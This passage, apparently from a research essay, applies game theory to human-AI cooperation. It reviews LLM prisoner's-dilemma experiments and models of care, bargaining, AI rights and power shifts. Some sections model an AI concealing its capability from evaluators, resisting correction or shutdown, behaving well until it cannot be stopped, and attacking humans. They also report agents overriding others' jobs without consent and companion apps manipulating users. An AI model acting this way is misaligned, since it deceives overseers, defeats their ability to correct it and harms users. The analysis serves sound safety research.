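Repetition can't be the whole explanation, though. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026), in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, describe a 2019 experiment in which bots playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but lost this advantage when participants learned that they were bots. Conversation may remove people's reluctance to cooperate with bots. Anwar and Georgalos can't confirm this, because none of their human pairs played without chat. They also ran their two chat conditions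 with GPT-5.2 at one university and the other two conditions at another. This difference could account for some of the 8-point gap between human and AI partners, but probably not for the much larger effect of chat.

### Language models as players

Early language models often cooperated, but probably not because they were weighing future rounds, which is how the theory of repeated games explains cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, almost regardless of how likely another round was. Akata and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4 didn't respond to this likelihood either, and that it tended not to forgive even a single defection. Experienced human players, by contrast, respond strongly to the chance of another round.

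Models that work through a problem before answering behave differently. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared three such reasoning models with models from the same companies that answer directly. Each played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times:

| Company | Answers directly | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95% cooperated | o1: 16% |
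| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3% |
| DeepSeek | V3: 3% | R1: 0% |

DeepSeek's V3 shows that a model can defect without explicit reasoning. The paired models may also differ in other parts of their training. A second experiment avoids this problem by using only GPT-4o. The model contributed to a shared pot in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly and in 33 per cent when it worked through 15 steps. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". The steps may have changed the model's goal as well as how much it reasoned.

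The models also divided a sum of money with a player who had no say in the split. GPT-4o split it equally in 99 per cent of trials. The o1 model gave nothing in 16 per cent and about half in the rest. A player needs a care weight of at least 1 to give up one unit so that someone else gains one, and a player with that weight would always cooperate in the running example. A dislike of unfairness fits o1's choices better than care does, because a player who feels guilty about being ahead might share a sum equally but still defect against a partner they don't trust. A model could also produce this pattern if its training text included people sharing when they divide money and textbooks recommending defection in games like the running example.

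Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but each additional o1 lowered the group's total. The models were told only that future interactions were uncertain, so they had no discount factor to reason with.

Reasoning about later rounds can support cooperation. In the running example, an agent that predicts only its partner's next move will defect, but one that recognises its partner's strategy as grim will cooperate if it is patient enough. Kang (2026) proves in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* that, under certain conditions, agents that infer a partner's strategy and plan for later rounds eventually play close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. One of these conditions is that their initial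 beliefs give some weight to the partner's actual strategy.

Kang's simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model playing against copies of itself, agreed with the theory. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, so the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation. Kang also added the planning method to the model, which may not plan this way on its own.

The way researchers collect a model's answers can change the result. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models on 121 one-shot games. More than 500 people had played the same games for lottery tickets at a festival in Barcelona in 2014. When Llama-3.1-8B had to reply with a single letter, its choices looked almost random. When the researchers had it reason in guided steps and used a second model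 to discard illogical answers, its cooperation rates closely followed those of the festival visitors (correlation 0.89). With the same method, Qwen2.5-7B followed the Nash equilibrium instead (correlation 0.93).

Llama had no chance to win the prize that the festival visitors wanted, so a model can reproduce a human pattern of cooperation without the incentive that people were responding to.

### Agents that serve different people

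*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested more recent models on tasks closer to real work. The models were Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6, and Qwen3.8-max. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. In each of 77 scenarios, several people needed the same limited resource, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. The researchers compared teams of agents, one for each person, with a single agent that served everyone.

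When 4 to 16 people shared a computing budget, teams of AI agents that could message each other did worse than a single agent. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30 per cent of the best possible result, while a single Opus 5 agent achieved 64 per cent. For Sonnet 5, teams achieved 12 per cent and a single agent 32 per cent.

Much of the teams' problem was inaction rather than divided loyalties, which a single agent serving everyone avoids because it resembles a player with a care weight of 1 for each person. In teams of four, 66 per cent of Sonnet 5 agents did something during the task, compared with 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, clearer instructions about booking raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, even though each caller still had their own agent. A single agent without those instructions achieved 84.3 per cent.

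When sharing the computing budget, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank others' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Yet runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Counting acts that look uncooperative is therefore a poor way to measure how much a team's members benefit each other.

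### Training agents to value others' rewards

Researchers can also build concern for others into what an agent learns to maximise. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) trained pairs of agents in the river-cleaning game that Willis and colleagues also used. They gave each agent a goal that weighted its own future rewards at 0.3 and its partner's at 0.7, with an adjustment that favoured whichever agent had less. When both agents have equal amounts, this equals a care weight of 7/3. The care weight falls to about 1.3 if the agent has half as much as its partner, and rises to about 4.1 if it has twice as much.

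The researchers measured total rewards, how equal the rewards were, how much the agents cleaned and how evenly they shared the cleaning. In a hard version, where cleaning failed half the time, both agents learned to clean in nine of ten training runs. When each agent instead maximised the average of the two rewards (equivalent to a care weight of 1), one agent did nearly all the cleaning in every run, and the pair collected about 40 per cent less reward. Further runs suggest that concern for fairness spread the cleaning more evenly but didn't increase the total.

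In this experiment, the researchers built care into the agents' goal. But both agents in a pair always had the same goal, so the results don't show what would happen if one of them met a selfish agent. That is a serious gap, especially since these agents tended not to punish free riders. The researchers also chose the weights after trying different values, so other weights may work less well.

*Self-other overlap* training changes a network's internal activity instead. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, trained language models to process statements about themselves and matching statements about others in a similar way. The models then gave deceptive answers less often in written scenarios. This is evidence about honesty in those scenarios, and only indirectly about care. A model could represent another party's situation much as it represents its own and still give that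 party's payoff no weight, just as a con artist can vividly imagine a victim's distress without minding it.

### Telling care from cooperative behaviour

Suppose a player can give up 1 to help a partner. The player may help because they care about the partner, because they expect something in return, or because a habit or an instruction tells them to cooperate. An experiment can separate these explanations by varying what the partner gains and whether anyone will find out:

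| Reason for helping | Partner gains 10 and can repay | Partner gains 10, nobody finds out | Partner gains nothing, nobody finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care (α = 0.3) | helps | helps | doesn't help |
| Expected return | helps | doesn't help | doesn't help |
| Habit or instruction | helps | helps | helps |

Most experiments with language models offer only one or two of these comparisons. Varying the partner's gain in smaller steps would also measure the care weight, because a player with α = 0.3 would start to help when the partner gains more than about 3.3. The results should stay the same when the researchers rename the options, change the story or remove any mention of cooperation. If they change, the model may just be repeating what people do in a game it recognises.

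The payoffs have to be real as well. When people play with an AI system, someone they might care about should receive what the system earns. A language model usually loses nothing when it gives up points that exist only in a prompt. A better test would make it give up something it otherwise works to get, such as time or computing power it needs to finish its own task.

Rewards during training are the hardest explanation to rule out. A model that was rewarded for seeming caring may help even when the prompt says that nobody will find out, because it learned to help in similar situations. Researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with such rewards and one without, and compare their choices. If only the first helped, the rewards would explain its help, but they might have produced either real care or a habit of seeming caring. To tell which, researchers would need to test the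 model in situations unlike any in its training, where seeming caring and benefiting the partner require different choices.

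## Proposals to bind humans and AI through mutual attachment

Several researchers want to rely on AI systems caring about people, even though such care is hard to verify. They want this because they expect AI to become too capable for people to control and too self-sufficient to need what people could offer in return.

### Love as a shared purpose

The AI researcher Joscha Bach argued for mutual attachment in 2023 in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 083*. He thinks people can't regulate or align a system much smarter than they are. If only coercion and trade tie such a system to people, it may conclude that it doesn't need them, and might then cover their fields with solar cells to power itself.

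The earlier results on outside options support this part of his argument. An AI that could do just as well without people would leave them their fields only if it cared about them or had already committed to doing so.

An AI might not have to care much about people to leave them what they need. If a field is worth 1 to the AI and 50 to the people who live off it, giving their interests 0.02 times the weight of its own is enough for the AI to leave the field alone. But that threshold would rise if the AI ran short of land or found a better use for the field.

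Bach borrows his idea of love from the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, whose virtues he reads as policies for separate agents that want to act as one. Faith is the willingness to serve a larger whole, such as a family or a nation. Love is the discovery that others serve it too, which is more specific than concern for another's welfare. Hope is the willingness to invest in the whole before it gives anything back.

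On this account, each party cares about a common project. Suppose each values its own payoff plus β times the project's success, and success is the sum of both payoffs. In the running example, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 + 6β and defecting is worth 5 + 5β, so each needs a β of at least 2 to cooperate. A β of 2 is equivalent to the care weight of 2/3 that mutual cooperation usually requires.

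However, the project might not include people's welfare. If its purpose is to learn as much as possible about the universe, and solar cells serve that better than wheat, an AI more devoted to it is less likely to leave people their fields. Bach's host, Jim Rutt, points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also united people behind a purpose. Bach answers that the underlying purpose of life is to preserve complexity against decay. He hopes that AI will want people to play a part in this, but gives no mechanism that would make it likely. He also suspects that much faster minds would relate to people as people relate to plants. Rutt hopes that they will be good gardeners, but Bach asks whether they would prune people.

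### A mother's concern for people

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, wants AI to care about people directly. He told a conference in August 2025 that any smart AI will soon develop two subgoals, staying alive and gaining more control (Fortune, 2025). He proposes giving AI something like a mother's concern for her baby, because that relationship is the only case he knows of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. ABC Color's *¿Y si el futuro de la IA es ser como una madre* (2026) contrasts this with building an obedient assistant and with keeping a tiger cub that may eat its owners once grown.

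This proposal relies on the AI having a high care weight. In the running example, an AI with a care weight above 2/3 cooperates whatever people do. People don't have to care about the AI, offer it anything or be able to punish it, which is an advantage if they are much weaker than the AI. They might exploit it, as many people exploited a cooperative program in the experiments, but the AI would accept that.

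An AI that cares about people might still not leave them in charge. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) describes an interview in which Hinton said that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control because that is how to get things done. Suppose people get 3 from their own decisions and would get 4 from the AI's, but also place a value of 2 on deciding for themselves. An AI that counts only the results would take over, leaving them with 4 instead of 5. According to ABC 17 News, Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, told CNN that the maternal framing is wrong and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. An AI could in principle give weight to people's wish to decide for themselves, but its developers would have to build that in as well.

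The philosopher Paul Thagard doubts that machines can have maternal care. In a criticism that TechCentral.ie summarises, he argues that human care depends on chemistry and physiology that computers lack, and that simulated care guarantees nothing once incentives change. The biology matters less for the game-theoretic models, because a care weight describes what a party chooses, whatever produces the choice. The warning about incentives is harder to answer, because a system that only imitates care may behave well until it could gain a lot by stopping.

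In October 2026, Hinton himself questioned whether developers could give AI a protective disposition that would survive if the system could change its own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

A caring AI does have a reason to keep its care. It would judge a proposed change by what it wants now, and it could foresee that without care it would start to cheat people. In the running example, if people went on cooperating, an AI with a care weight of α would value its own switch to cheating at

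5 − (3 + 3α) = 2 − 3α

At α = 1, the AI would lose 1 per round by its present standards if a rewrite removed its care, so it would reject the rewrite. At α = 0.7 it would lose only 0.1, so it would accept the rewrite if that also improved its own results by more than 0.1 per round.

The AI's care could also weaken by accident. If each rewrite reduced it by 1 per cent without the AI noticing, a weight that started at 1 would fall below 2/3 after 41 rewrites. A high starting weight helps, but the AI would also have to know how to measure changes in its values and check each new version for them.

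Hinton supports containing AI as well as relying on care. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to do this.

### Raising AI towards independence

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, object to asking AI to serve human goals while people ignore the AI's own. They argue that an AI that becomes stronger than people has no robust reason to stay cooperative if it gets nothing in return. They also expect attempts at permanent control to provoke resistance.

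Mossakowski and Grass propose "autonomy-supporting parenting" as an alternative. Developers would start with strong guidance and gradually hand over decisions, beginning in limited areas. They would include the AI's preferences in its training rewards, negotiate its guiding principles with it and discuss a shutdown with it instead of just announcing one. The aim is for the AI to develop its own values and not merely comply. Mossakowski and Grass argue that control has to succeed forever, while early failures under their approach would happen when AI is still weak and people can recover.

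They hope this will lead towards a Berge equilibrium, in which each side does what is best for the other. They set three conditions for it:

- *Transparency*: each side knows what the other wants well enough to provide it.
- *Mutual modelling*: each side believes that the other is trying to do the same.
- *Trust*: each side can detect defection, and a defector's reputation suffers.

Mossakowski and Grass say that current AI development meets none of these conditions. Even developers can't see what an AI system values, and AI systems have no reason to think that people are trying to benefit them and no way to respond if people defect.

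If the condition about trust were met, however, a Berge equilibrium might not be necessary, because patient selfish players could sustain cooperation too. If it weren't met, a side that put the other's interests first would be easy to exploit. Perhaps for this reason, Mossakowski and Grass describe a preference for following one's own moral norms as more robust. An AI with this preference would cooperate with people even if they couldn't enforce anything, but only if its norms favoured doing so.

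Gradual trust also gives a selfish AI a reason to wait. Suppose the payoffs in the running example double at each stage, and if the AI cheats, people shut it down, after which it gets nothing. Cheating now gives it 5. Cooperating now and cheating at the next stage gives it 3 + 10δ, which is more if δ is above 0.2. The same comparison applies at every stage, so all but the most impatient selfish systems behave well until people can no longer shut them down. Early failures would reveal careless and impatient systems, but a long record of good behaviour would be weak evidence that a patient system cares.

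Mossakowski and Grass give one practical example, Cade, a system of four agents that uses the language model Claude and contacted them by email. Over about three months, its operator went from approving every action outside the system to only checking the results. Cade logs occasions when its training conflicted with positions it had stated. It gave way to its training six times without noticing and held to its position once. Mossakowski and Grass suggest that such a log might measure strength of character. But the log measures independence from training, so a system that held firm in pursuit of something harmful would score just as well.

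Yi Zeng and colleagues proposed a related idea, *co-alignment*, in 2025. They would combine outside oversight with AI that uses empathy and self-reflection to work out what people want. People and AI would also adjust their values to each other over time. Oversight would give the AI a reason to cooperate even if it did not care about people, as long as they could still detect and correct bad behaviour. Mutual adjustment makes success harder to judge, because if people and an AI come to agree, the AI may have learned what is good for them or may have changed what they want.

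### What attachment does to people

People already form attachments to companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. In *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment* (2025), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues argue that a person's preferences change during such a relationship, so giving users what they want at the moment isn't a sufficient goal. They warn of "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings in ways that harm the user's long-term wellbeing.

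In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), the psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined how six popular companion apps responded to 1,200 farewells. About four in ten replies used guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or similar tactics to try to keep the user from leaving. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as much further engagement as ordinary ones. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

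The extra engagement followed a single goodbye, so it doesn't show that manipulation keeps people on an app for months. The same tactics also made participants more inclined to stop using the app. In other experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a person.

A user's main way to punish an app is to leave it. Suppose that the developer gets the running example's payoffs: 3 per round from treating a user well, 5 from manipulating them, and nothing once they leave. If a manipulated user leaves with probability x after each round, good treatment pays at least as well if

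x ≥ (T − R)(1 − δ)/(δR)

At δ = 0.9 the threshold is about 7.4 per cent. If manipulated users have a 10 per cent chance of leaving, a developer can expect a total of 26.3 from manipulating them, compared with 30 from treating them well. If attachment halves that chance to 5 per cent, the expected total from manipulation rises to 34.5.

Attachment can make a user less likely to leave an AI companion in two ways. A user who would grieve for the companion has a worse outside option, and a user who cares about it may also feel that leaving would hurt it. When the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, De Freitas and colleagues found that users reacted as if they had lost a partner. The developer collects the money, so a user who stays out of sympathy for the character may put up with bad treatment without benefiting the character.

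The same reluctance can affect decisions about a whole model. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying customers within days after users protested, some of whom said they had lost a friend. That withdrawal was not urgent, but if a company had to withdraw a model because it was dangerous, similar protests could cause a harmful delay.

### Whom the AI should care about

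An AI could care about its user, its developer or humanity as a whole. Suppose a favour would benefit a user by 3 units and harm each of 100 other people by 0.1 units. An AI that cares only about its user does the favour, although people as a group lose 7 units. An AI that gives everyone equal weight refuses. An AI that cares only about its developer does the favour if the user will pay the developer more than the others would pay to prevent it.

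Hinton's comparison leaves open whether an AI should care for its own user or for all of humanity, because a mother's concern is usually for her own child. Millions of AI systems that were each devoted to one person might fight over whatever their users wanted. *Worse Together* found in experiments that agents serving different people did worse with shared resources than a single agent serving everyone. AI systems that cared about humanity as a whole would avoid that conflict, but they would sacrifice their own users if enough other people gained.

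A person's bond with a companion chatbot is little evidence that AI would protect people in general. A chatbot could be devoted to its user and indifferent to everyone else, or seem devoted because that earns its developer money. Mossakowski and Grass acknowledge a similar gap in their proposal. They think it should work between a development team and a single AI system, but leave open how it would apply to a large company and its models.

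### Bargains that need no affection

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose a tie between humans and AI that would work even if neither cared about the other. *From Conflict to Coexistence* describes their paper as one of the first explicit game-theoretic analyses of relations between humans and highly capable AI.

They start from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company has good reason to shut down or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has good reason to resist. Each side can "attack", which means trying to disempower the other permanently, or "ignore" the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs are those of the running example multiplied by 1,000, with attack as defection:

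| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Attacking is the dominant strategy for both humans and the AI. Repeated interaction doesn't encourage cooperation as it does in an ordinary repeated game, because a successful attack leaves nobody able to retaliate. Threats of legal punishment don't deter the AI either, since it already expects people to shut it down if they can.

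Salib and Goldstein first consider giving AI systems basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. People could still make the AI work for them, so their uncooperative choice becomes "exploit":

| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The only equilibrium is now for people to exploit the AI and for the AI to obey. Both do better than they would in a war, but Salib and Goldstein point out that the situation becomes less safe if people grow more altruistic. Once people have a care weight of 1/3 for the AI, they are willing to leave it alone. A selfish AI then attacks, because attacking gives it 5,000 instead of 3,000, and people get nothing. Leaving the AI alone is safe only if it has a care weight of at least 2/3 for people. Attachment could therefore do harm if people develop it before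 the AI does.

The protections also work only for some payoffs. They have to give an obedient AI more than it would get from war, while leaving people with more than they would get by ignoring it. This is possible only if

T > R + P

when S is 0. It holds in the running example, where 5 is more than 4, but fails if T is 3.999, as Salib and Goldstein show, and in the second example, where T is 4 and R + P is 5. The AI may also doubt that people will keep their word, because every improvement in its treatment comes at people's expense. And if people expect AI to grow stronger, they may want to attack while they still can.

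Salib and Goldstein therefore recommend giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. People might then trade computing power for a cure for a disease. Courts could enforce small bargains like this, but not a promise not to destroy the other side, because no victim would be left to sue. Both sides would gain from each trade, and war would end all future trade. Property would also give AI systems something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them.

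In the running example, peace is worth 3 to each side and attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 5, so trade must add at least 2 to the value of peace for it to match attacking. If trade gives each side an extra 0.3 per round and δ is 0.9, the trade is worth 3 in total, which raises the value of peace to 6.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because staying peaceful when the other side attacks yields 0, while attacking too yields 1. Each side will keep the peace only if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. If trade were worth 11, a 10 per cent chance would be enough. Large gains from trade can therefore make peace possible with little trust, but each side still needs some.

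Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to AI systems of moderate power, a broad range around human ability. They exclude systems that could reliably overpower humanity, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking. They add that even a superintelligent AI might not belong in the excluded group, because it could still gain by leaving some work to people.

The model also treats humanity as one player. In practice, a company that shuts down or retrains a system gets most of the benefit, while everyone shares the risk that the system retaliates. Companies could also lose income if AI systems owned what they earned, so companies may oppose these rights even if the rights would make people as a whole safer.

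### Whether people should yield first

According to Mossakowski and Grass, the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig (2025) argues that humans and AI could end up at war even if both mean well, once each side is able to eliminate the other. He models this as an *assurance game*, another name for a Stag Hunt, so only fear gives either side a reason to attack. He proposes that people surrender first, which would remove the AI's reason to fear them. He argues that this is people's best option if the chance that the AI has cooperative motives is above a fairly moderate threshold.

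Lowering T from 5 to 2 turns the running example into such a game. If people surrender, they get 3 from an AI with cooperative motives and 0 from a hostile one. If the alternative is a war that gives them 1, they should surrender when the AI is at least 1/3 likely to be cooperative. If they could win by striking first and get 2, the threshold would be 2/3. Whether to surrender depends heavily on what people would get otherwise. It also depends on how well they can judge the AI's motives, and a hostile AI would have reason to seem cooperative.

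Mossakowski and Grass object that the model is too static because it gives each side one turn and only the options of attack and surrender, while real people could show by their conduct that they are willing to cooperate. Mossakowski and Grass think the two sides could reach a lasting peace through mutual recognition and shared institutions.

More turns would help people only while they could still respond to what the AI did. After a surrender, they could not punish an AI whose motives changed or whose care weakened. But they would eventually lose that power even if they refused to surrender. Mossakowski and Grass themselves say that people will no longer be able to enforce an equilibrium once AI surpasses them. Any institutions that depend on human enforcement would therefore have to win the AI's support before then.

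## What happens to cooperation as AI needs people less

AI systems may gradually take over the work that keeps them running, which would leave people with less to offer them and less power to enforce a bargain. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) argues that exchange, control or law can keep the relationship good for people, whatever AI cares about, only while people have leverage over it, and that afterwards people depend on AI caring about them.

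### Shares, capability and independence

In Mohseni's model, humans and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land and energy. Humans get a share x and the AI gets 1 − x. The human payoff is

1 − e^(−sx)

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. AI raises s, so humans can reach the baseline with a smaller share, x_h, which equals 1/s. If s is 4, they need a quarter of the resources.

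The AI pursues a goal of its own. Its output towards that goal is κ(1 − x), where κ is its capability, as long as humans get at least x̄, the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. If they get less, its output falls to θκ(1 − x). Here θ is the AI's independence, which is 0 if it can produce nothing without people and 1 if it loses nothing by doing without them. The AI's payoff is

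(1 − alignment) × goal output + alignment × human payoff

Mohseni uses α for alignment, which differs from the care weight used so far. Alignment is the human payoff's share of everything the AI values. An alignment of 0.5 corresponds to a care weight of 1, and an alignment of 0.9 corresponds to a care weight of 9.

A relationship is *mutualistic* if each side does better than it would without the other. Mohseni calls it an *exchange mutualism* if both sides would benefit even if the AI didn't care about humans, and a *care mutualism* if both benefit only because the AI does care about them.

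### What an indifferent AI would pay

Suppose the AI doesn't care about humans at all. If it gives them a share x that sustains their work, it gets κ(1 − x). If it gives them nothing, it gets κθ. It therefore gains from the relationship only if x is below 1 − θ. Humans gain only if x is above x_h, and they can keep working only if x is at least x̄. A share that meets all three conditions exists only if

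θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

With s = 4 and x̄ no higher than 0.25, exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.75. If θ is 0.8, the AI can produce 80 per cent as much without people as with them. It would then give them less than 20 per cent of the resources, but they need 25 per cent.

Capability, κ, cancels out of the condition because it multiplies both what the AI gets with people and what it gets without them. A very capable AI that still needed people could give them as large a share as a weak AI could, and still gain from cooperating.

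People may also have leverage because they can do damage. Let γ be the fraction of its maximum output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed. A fully independent AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them above their baseline only if γ were greater than x_h. Suppose people could destroy 5 units of its output. At κ = 10 that is half the total, more than the quarter they need. At κ = 100 it is only a twentieth. Even when the threat works, the relationship isn't mutualistic, because the AI would do better if people didn't exist.

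### How a peaceful bargain can leave people worse off

Even when a mutually beneficial share exists, the two sides may agree on a different one. Bargaining guarantees each side only its *disagreement point*, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. For humans, this can be less than the pre-AI baseline, because they might lose a war or the AI might outbid them for land and energy.

Mohseni uses a standard solution from bargaining theory, in which the agreed share maximises

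(human gain)^(1 − p) × (AI gain)^p

Each gain is measured from that side's disagreement point, and p is the AI's bargaining power, which stands for advantages such as patience and speed. In the table, s is 4, θ is 0.5, x̄ is 0.05, the AI has no care, and a breakdown would cost humans half of their pre-AI payoff:

| AI's bargaining power p | Human share | Human payoff (baseline 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
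| 0.2 | 37% | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 26% | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 17% | 0.49 |
| close to 1 | 9% | 0.32 |

The exchange condition holds in every row, since 0.5 is below 0.75, but humans end up above their baseline only in the first two. In the last row, the AI would lose half of its output if people stopped working, but people end up half as well off as they were before the AI existed. They accept because refusing would be no better. The agreement is also Pareto efficient, so neither peace nor efficiency is evidence that people have benefited.

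### How much care must replace need

Once θ reaches 1, any share left to humans lowers the AI's output, so only care can keep them above the baseline. If the AI also holds all the bargaining power, it raises their share as long as the last bit is worth more to it in human payoff than in goal output. At x_h this requires an alignment above

κ/(κ + u′_H(x_h))

where u′_H(x_h) is how fast the human payoff rises with more resources at that share. It equals s/e, or about 1.47 when s is 4. Mohseni also derives a minimum that applies however the two sides bargain, κx_h/(κx_h + 0.63).

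| Capability κ | Human productivity s | Alignment needed if the AI has all the bargaining power | Minimum under any bargain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.73 | 0.61 |

In the first two rows, the AI's use for resources grows while humans need as much as before, so the AI gives up more and more by leaving them their share. In the last two, human productivity keeps pace with the AI's capability, and the alignment needed stays constant.

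These values depend on the units. Multiplying every human payoff by ten, as when changing pounds into ten-pence pieces, would change the 0.87 in the first row to 0.40 without changing the AI's behaviour. An alignment of 0.9 therefore means little by itself. But the required alignment in the first two rows would approach 1 in any fixed units.

The AI must also care about human welfare itself. If training makes it care about a measurable proxy that captures only half of each change in human welfare, the effective care weight halves, and an alignment of 0.9 works like one of 0.82.

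Care for people's consumption may not be enough, because people may also want to be able to correct the AI. Suppose they give control and consumption equal weight, and no gain in consumption could make up for losing all control. Suppose also that the AI has all the bargaining power and its goal is worth at most 1 to it. If full control would let people correct the AI 20 per cent of the time, an alignment of about 0.29 is enough for it to accept their control. If they would correct it 80 per cent of the time, it needs an alignment of about 0.62, so better oversight gives the AI more reason to resist being overseen. The alignment needed doesn't depend on how capable the AI is.

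### Promises from a party that is growing stronger

People could try to settle the terms of cooperation while AI still needs their help. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such agreements are hard to make. A state whose power is rising can't credibly promise to keep to today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Its rival may attack now to avoid the worse terms it would otherwise have to accept later. In 1914, for example, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger.

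The same problem can arise between humans and AI. Suppose they divide something worth 1 in each round and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. A war would take 1 from each side and give everything else to the winner. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war now and a 70 per cent chance from the next round on.

If humans fight now, they can expect 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If they wait, the AI needs to offer them only what they could get by fighting later, which is 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2. Even if they took everything in the current round, waiting would be worth only 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so they fight. Yet both sides would prefer a permanent division that gave humans 70 per cent, because humans would get 7 instead of 6 and the AI would get 3 instead of 2.

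In Fearon's model, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning now and later, and c is the declining side's cost of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more general rule, by which bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by avoiding war. Here they would save 2. The value of war to the AI rises from 2 to 6, which after discounting is a shift of 3.4.

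If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 40 per cent, the shift would be 0.7 and peace would be possible, but it would still depend on later bargaining. If the AI then took everything saved by avoiding war, humans would get at most 5.5 by waiting and would still prefer to fight. A slow transition therefore helps people most if they keep some bargaining power afterwards.

In Mohseni's version, humans can preserve the current agreement by halting the transition instead of fighting. In one example with many possible later situations, humans halt in 65 per cent of them if the AI does not care about them, even though some other agreement would have been better for both sides. That share rises to 86 per cent at an alignment of 0.8, because the AI's care gives humans a better deal before the transition, so they have more to lose. It falls to zero once alignment reaches 0.998.

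*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) points out that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models want peace so that they can keep growing. An AI whose power was growing would also avoid conflict for this reason, so people could learn little from its peaceful behaviour about what it would demand later.

A binding commitment could keep cooperation from breaking down. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AI systems might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes how an agent could use commitments to shift risks onto others. Mohseni adds that any commitment device would have to bind a party that may later outwit whoever enforces it, and that its terms would reflect each side's bargaining power at the time of the agreement. People would therefore get better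 terms by building it early.

Fearon mentions another remedy, in which the rising side gives up some sources of its new strength. For AI, this could mean leaving chip factories under human control, so that it would still need people.

### Why an AI might hide its capability

People can halt the transition in time only if they know how capable the AI is. Rivals often have reason to conceal how capable they are. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Fearon argues that Japan couldn't correct the Russians' mistake, because the Russians wouldn't have believed mere announcements, and explaining Japan's plans would have made the plans less likely to work.

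Mohseni considers an AI that people would halt if they knew it was highly capable. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators detect concealment 60 per cent of the time. The AI then hides its capability if the act of hiding lowers its payoff by less than 4. When highly capable systems are rare enough for people to keep trusting low scores, caring and uncaring systems both do this, so concealment is no evidence that an AI lacks care. In that case, a low score is also only weak evidence that an AI lacks capability.

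The result assumes that people base their decision on capability alone and that a caring AI places no value on honesty. People could weaken the incentive to hide by also letting capable systems continue when there is good evidence that they are safe.

### Less caring variants and scarce inputs

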